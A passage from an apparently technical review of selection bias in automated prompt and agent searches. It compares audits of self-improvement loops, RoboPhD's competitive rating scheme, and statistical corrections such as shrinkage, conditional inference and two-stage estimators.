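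Across four benchmarks, EvalAlloc's winners averaged 70.8% on separate test items with one search program and 72.3% with another. Scoring every design on every item gave 69.7% and 70.9%. With three runs per setting, both differences are smaller than one standard error, so the safe conclusion is that EvalAlloc finds designs of similar quality with about half as many evaluations.

The final comparison, which re-measures the leading candidates before choosing one, took more than a third of EvalAlloc's evaluations. When Luo and colleagues skipped it and picked the winner from the search scores, test performance fell by 1.7 points on average, with drops on all four benchmarks. But the final comparison still chooses by score on the same 300 search items, so the winner's score is still inflated, and Luo and colleagues took their reported results from separate test items.

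They also found that they could rank similar designs more accurately, with the same number of evaluations, by giving every design the same informative items, meaning items that some designs get right and others get wrong. When designs had true scores within 3 points of each other, using the same 60 informative items put 73% of pairs in the right order, compared with 63% when each design got its own random 60 items.

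### A small audit of a self-improvement loop

One way to audit a loop that rewrites its own instructions is to score its first and latest versions on items it has never used. Hu and Tang did this for 151 loops with 16 selection items and 55 loops with 256 selection items. They compared several estimates of each loop's gain with its gain on 300 other held-out items. The table gives the estimates' root-mean-square error in points, which combines bias and random error.

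| Estimate of the gain | Extra evaluations | Error, 16-item loops | Error, 256-item loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loop's own scores | 0 | 15.5 | 4.7 |
| Audit on 16 items | 32 | 10.7 | 12.3 |
| Audit on 32 items | 64 | 7.7 | 9.0 |
| Audit on 64 items | 128 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| Audit on 128 items | 256 | 4.4 | 5.1 |

With 16 selection items, a loop has 1,280 planned candidate evaluations. An audit on 64 items adds 128, a tenth as many, and cuts the error from 15.5 points to 5.7. The average true gain of these loops was only 6.2 points, so one audit of this size can't reliably distinguish a typical gain from no gain. Hu and Tang estimate that resolving gains of a few points would take a few hundred items.

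For the 256-item loops, the loop's own scores were more accurate than any of the audits, even though they overstated the gain by 1.8 points on average. A small bias can cause less error than the random variation in a small test. But a loop of this size has a planned budget of 20,480 evaluations, and a tenth of that would cover an audit on about 1,000 items. The supply of unused items is then more likely to limit the audit's size than the evaluation budget is.

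The audit is also more useful for a set of loops than for one. Averaging 25 independent audits would reduce the random error from 5.7 points to about 1.1, but the average of 25 self-reports from 16-item loops would still be about 11 points too high.

### RoboPhD's case against validation

Borthwick, Ash and Galczak argue in *RoboPhD* (April 2026) for dropping the validation set, meaning a selection set that the search uses only to rank candidates. Such a set normally returns just an average score, so the evaluations spent on it don't help the search write a better candidate. RoboPhD instead spends its whole budget on competition between agents.

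In each round of RoboPhD, three agents attempt the same 20 randomly chosen training problems. The results update each agent's Elo rating, a system from chess in which beating a strong opponent earns more than beating a weak one. A language model then examines where the agents' answers differed and writes a new agent for the next round. With 1,500 evaluations, RoboPhD runs about 21 rounds, while GEPA, the prompt optimizer described earlier, fully validates only about seven candidates with a 200-item validation set and 13 with a 100-item one.

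Borthwick and colleagues compared RoboPhD with GEPA and their version of Autoresearch, giving all three the same budget. Autoresearch edits code and keeps each change that improves the validation score. The last row gives the cost of running computing jobs, so lower is better.

| Task | Starting agent | RoboPhD | Autoresearch | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract puzzles | 27.8% | 65.8% | 54.2% | 58.5% |
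| Database queries | 52.2% | 64.5% | 60.7% | 60.4% |
| Financial documents | 17.7% | 50.4% | 48.2% | 40.0% |
| Cloud scheduling | 96.5 | 90.7 | 87.6 | 89.3 |

RoboPhD came first on three of the four tasks. Borthwick and colleagues found that cutting the validation set from 200 items to 100 improved the test results of both rivals on every task. They conclude that the best validation set size under a tight budget tends towards zero.

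The comparison suggests that 200 items were too many for a budget of 1,500, but it doesn't test anything between zero and 100. In Hu and Tang's runs, GEPA gained about as much with 16 validation items as with 256. RoboPhD also differs from its rivals in other ways, such as testing each new agent on earlier problems and revising it before it enters the competition. Without this step, RoboPhD's score on financial documents fell from 50.4% to 41.2%, below Autoresearch's. The paper gives only one result per method and task, so the differences may partly reflect chance variation between searches.

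Borthwick and colleagues accept that 20 problems cannot reliably distinguish similar agents. They calculate that if three agents have true accuracies of 70, 69 and 68%, the best comes first in 45% of rounds, and they compare this with 33% for a random choice. The 45% seems to include ties for first place. If ties count, three identical agents would each come first about 40% of the time, so a single round is even less informative than the paper suggests. Ratings combine results from many rounds, but after 30 simulated rounds the best agent still had the highest rating only 47% of the time. Choosing the wrong agent matters little when they are this close, since picking the worst of the three lowers true accuracy by only 2 percentage points.

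The winner of a search still needs a final test, because an agent reaches the top of the ratings partly by luck. Borthwick and colleagues measured the winners on separate test sets of 400 to 1,534 problems. Those evaluations don't count towards the search budget of 1,500, and for database queries, testing a single agent takes more evaluations than the whole search. The results therefore support doing less validation during a search, but not skipping the final test.

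### Correcting a score without new runs

When the researcher has no runs or items left, several methods can estimate the winner's quality from the search scores alone. The table compares them for the 25-candidate plan, assuming that the winner averaged 2.8 points over its four runs and the runner-up averaged 2.2, a typical gap. The last row adds 20 new runs of the winner, assumed to average 1.5 points.

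| Method | New runs | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search score | 0 | 2.8 | 0.8 to 4.8 |
| Shrinkage | 0 | 1.4 | 0.0 to 2.8 |
| Conditional on winning | 0 | 2.0 | −3.5 to 4.7 |
| New runs alone | 20 | 1.5 | 0.6 to 2.4 |

**Shrinkage** moves each score towards the average of all candidates. Here half of the variation in scores comes from true quality, so the winner keeps half of its lead, or 1.4 points. Efron (2011), in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias*, examines a more flexible version. For a score z with normal noise of standard deviation e, the formula is

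**corrected score = z + e² × (slope of log p at z)**

where p is the distribution of measured scores. Near the top of the field, scores become rarer as they rise, so the slope is negative and the formula lowers the winner's score. If p is normal with variance σ², the slope is −z/σ², and with e = 1 and σ² = 2 the winner's corrected score is again 1.4. The formula doesn't require the distribution of true quality. As *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* explains for genetic studies, it is enough to estimate p from the scores themselves. That works best with thousands of candidates, since the winner lies at the edge of the distribution, where there are few scores to estimate the slope from.

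Shrinkage also helps in choosing between candidates with different numbers of runs. In the example, a candidate that scored 3.0 in a single run has an expected quality of 0.6, and one that averaged 1.5 over four runs has 0.75. Ranking by raw score would put the first candidate ahead, even though its expected quality is lower.

The accuracy of the shrinkage correction depends on how well the assumed spread of quality matches the real one. *Estimation in multi‐arm two‐stage trials with treatment selection and time‐to‐event endpoint* tested shrinkage in simulations of medical trials that drop all but the best treatment. It worked very well when all treatments were equally good, but when they differed greatly it was more biased than the uncorrected estimate, because it pulled the estimate for an outstanding treatment towards those of much worse ones. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs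 I* describes a method in which the researcher specifies the plausible effects in advance, and notes that an overoptimistic choice leads to little or no shrinkage.

Self-improvement loops also accumulate luck when they reuse items. When Hu and Tang used the loop's own data to shrink the estimated gain from each accepted change, the average overstatement with 16 items fell from 10.8 points to 0.7. But the method overcorrected on TREC and undercorrected on Banking77 and GSM8K, with average errors from −8.5 to +5.8 points under greedy acceptance. Its overall error was 10.7 points, no better than an audit on 16 new items.

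**Conditional inference** uses the fact that the winner had to beat the runner-up. Andrews and colleagues treat the winner's score as a draw from a normal distribution cut off below the runner-up's score. Their estimate is the true quality that would make the observed score the median of that cut-off distribution. This estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, whichever candidate wins, and requires no assumption about how quality varies. They build the interval the same way from other percentiles.

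The correction is almost zero when one candidate is far ahead, but the method breaks down in practice when two are close, which is common late in a search. If the runner-up in the example had scored 2.7 instead of 2.2, the estimate for the winner would be −4.0, which is absurd for the candidate with the best score. A score just above the cut-off suggests a low true quality but gives little idea of how low.

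Andrews and colleagues therefore recommend a hybrid as the default. It first computes a wide interval that allows for every possible winner, then applies the conditional method within that interval. They tried both methods on choosing neighbourhoods where children from poorer families go on to earn more. Across 50 American regions, the average width of the 95% interval was 1.1 percentile points of adult income without a correction, 3.6 with the hybrid and 21.5 with the conditional method.

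The narrower hybrid interval gives a weaker guarantee. It contains the true value 95% of the time on average across all possible winners, while the conditional interval does so for each winner separately. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) emphasises that the average guarantee does not imply the conditional one. The average guarantee is enough for a team that runs many searches and wants most of its intervals to be right. A team making a claim about one particular winner may want the conditional guarantee, but the conditional interval is often too wide to use.

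In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) compared corrections in simulated experiments and found that none was best for every purpose. Cross-fitting gave the least biased estimates when the options were similar. It picks a winner on one part of the data and scores it on another, then swaps the parts. When the options were far apart, the uncorrected score did best. It was also the best guide to which option to choose. Reducing the bias often increased the random error, so a corrected estimate could leave a manager less sure that the winner beat the existing version. The hybrid intervals were wider than necessary.

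### Combining the search and confirmation runs

Averaging the winner's search runs with its new runs brings back part of the luck that got it selected, but ignoring the search runs seems wasteful. Medical statisticians face the same problem in "drop-the-losers" trials, which test several treatments, keep the best and then test it on new patients. In 1989, Cohen and Sackrowitz published an unbiased way to combine the results from both stages. Bowden and Glimm (2013), in *Conditionally unbiased and near unbiased estimation of the selected treatment mean*, explain how it works and extend the idea to trials with more stages.

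The method starts with the average score over all the winner's runs, from both the search and the confirmation. Many pairs of search and confirmation scores could have produced that average. The method discards the pairs in which the candidate would not have won the search and takes the expected confirmation score over the rest. The result is unbiased because the confirmation score is unbiased, and it varies less than the confirmation score alone because it also uses the search runs.

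In the example, the winner averaged 2.8 over four search runs and 1.5 over 20 new ones. The plain average of all 24 runs is 1.72. With the runner-up at 2.2, the two-stage estimate is 1.50, the same as the new runs alone. If the runner-up had scored only 0.5, the estimate would be 1.68, because a candidate with such a clear lead didn't need much luck to win. The method gives the search runs more weight when the winner's lead is larger. But with five times as many new runs as old ones, the method adds little precision.

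The guarantee holds only if the confirmation stage always takes place. *Conditionally unbiased estimation in phase II/III clinical trials with early stopping* points out that the estimator becomes biased if researchers skip the second stage when the first looks disappointing, and derives a version that allows for this. Many estimators of this kind assume that the noise variance is known exactly. Cohen and Sackrowitz gave one for a variance that is unknown but the same for every candidate, and Robertson and Glimm (2018), in *Conditionally unbiased estimation in the normal setting with unknown variances*, extend it to several finalists and to stages of different sizes.

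An unbiased estimate isn't always the most accurate one. Bowden, Brannath and Glimm (2014), in *Empirical Bayes estimation of the selected treatment mean for two-stage drop-the-loser trials*, note that bias corrections can have large errors and propose shrinkage for these trials instead. A team that only wants a good forecast might reasonably accept a little bias in exchange for a smaller error, but a published claim of improvement is easier to defend if the estimate is unbiased.

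### When to use fresh data alone

For most automated searches, it is better to re-estimate the winner from fresh data alone, by averaging new runs on new items. Conditional inference and the two-stage estimator both need an exact description of how the winner was chosen, which this average does not. That description is simple for a drop-the-losers trial, where the treatments are fixed and the one with the highest average wins. An adaptive search has no fixed list of candidates, so it is hard to write down which results would have led to the same winner.

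The corrections are still useful for planning. A researcher can use a shrunken score instead of the inflated search score to work out how many runs the confirmation needs. Shrunken scores can also help the researcher choose which finalists get new runs, since a mistake at that stage affects the choice but not the final estimate.

### The safeguards compared

| Safeguard | Error removed | Error left | Main cost |
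|---|---|---|---|
| New seeds | Luck of the winner's original runs | Luck with the test items, faulty scoring | Repeated runs of winner and baseline |
| Held-back test | Luck with the selection items | Seed luck if the claim is about a recipe, faulty scoring | Items withheld from training and search |
| Limited feedback from a reused test | Most leakage of test answers into later candidates | Luck when the test is small | Less information to guide the search |
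| Declared budget | Hidden choices about stopping, metrics and reporting | The winner's inflated search score | Less freedom to change the plan |
| Correction for many comparisons | Most false positives in a set of tests | Overstated size of the gain | More data or lower power |
| Strict acceptance rule | Most useless changes in a long search | Inflation from reused items | Missed improvements |
| Re-measuring the leading candidates | Some wrong choices of winner | New selection luck in the winning score | Runs for several candidates |
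| Shrinkage | Average overstatement, if the assumed spread is right | Large errors for single winners, luck shared by all candidates | Almost none |
| Conditional interval | Selection bias for a fixed list of candidates | Bias if the search was adaptive | Very wide intervals after near-ties |
| Two-stage estimator | Selection bias, while still using the search runs | Bias if the search was adaptive or confirmation was optional | New runs, though fewer than with fresh data alone |
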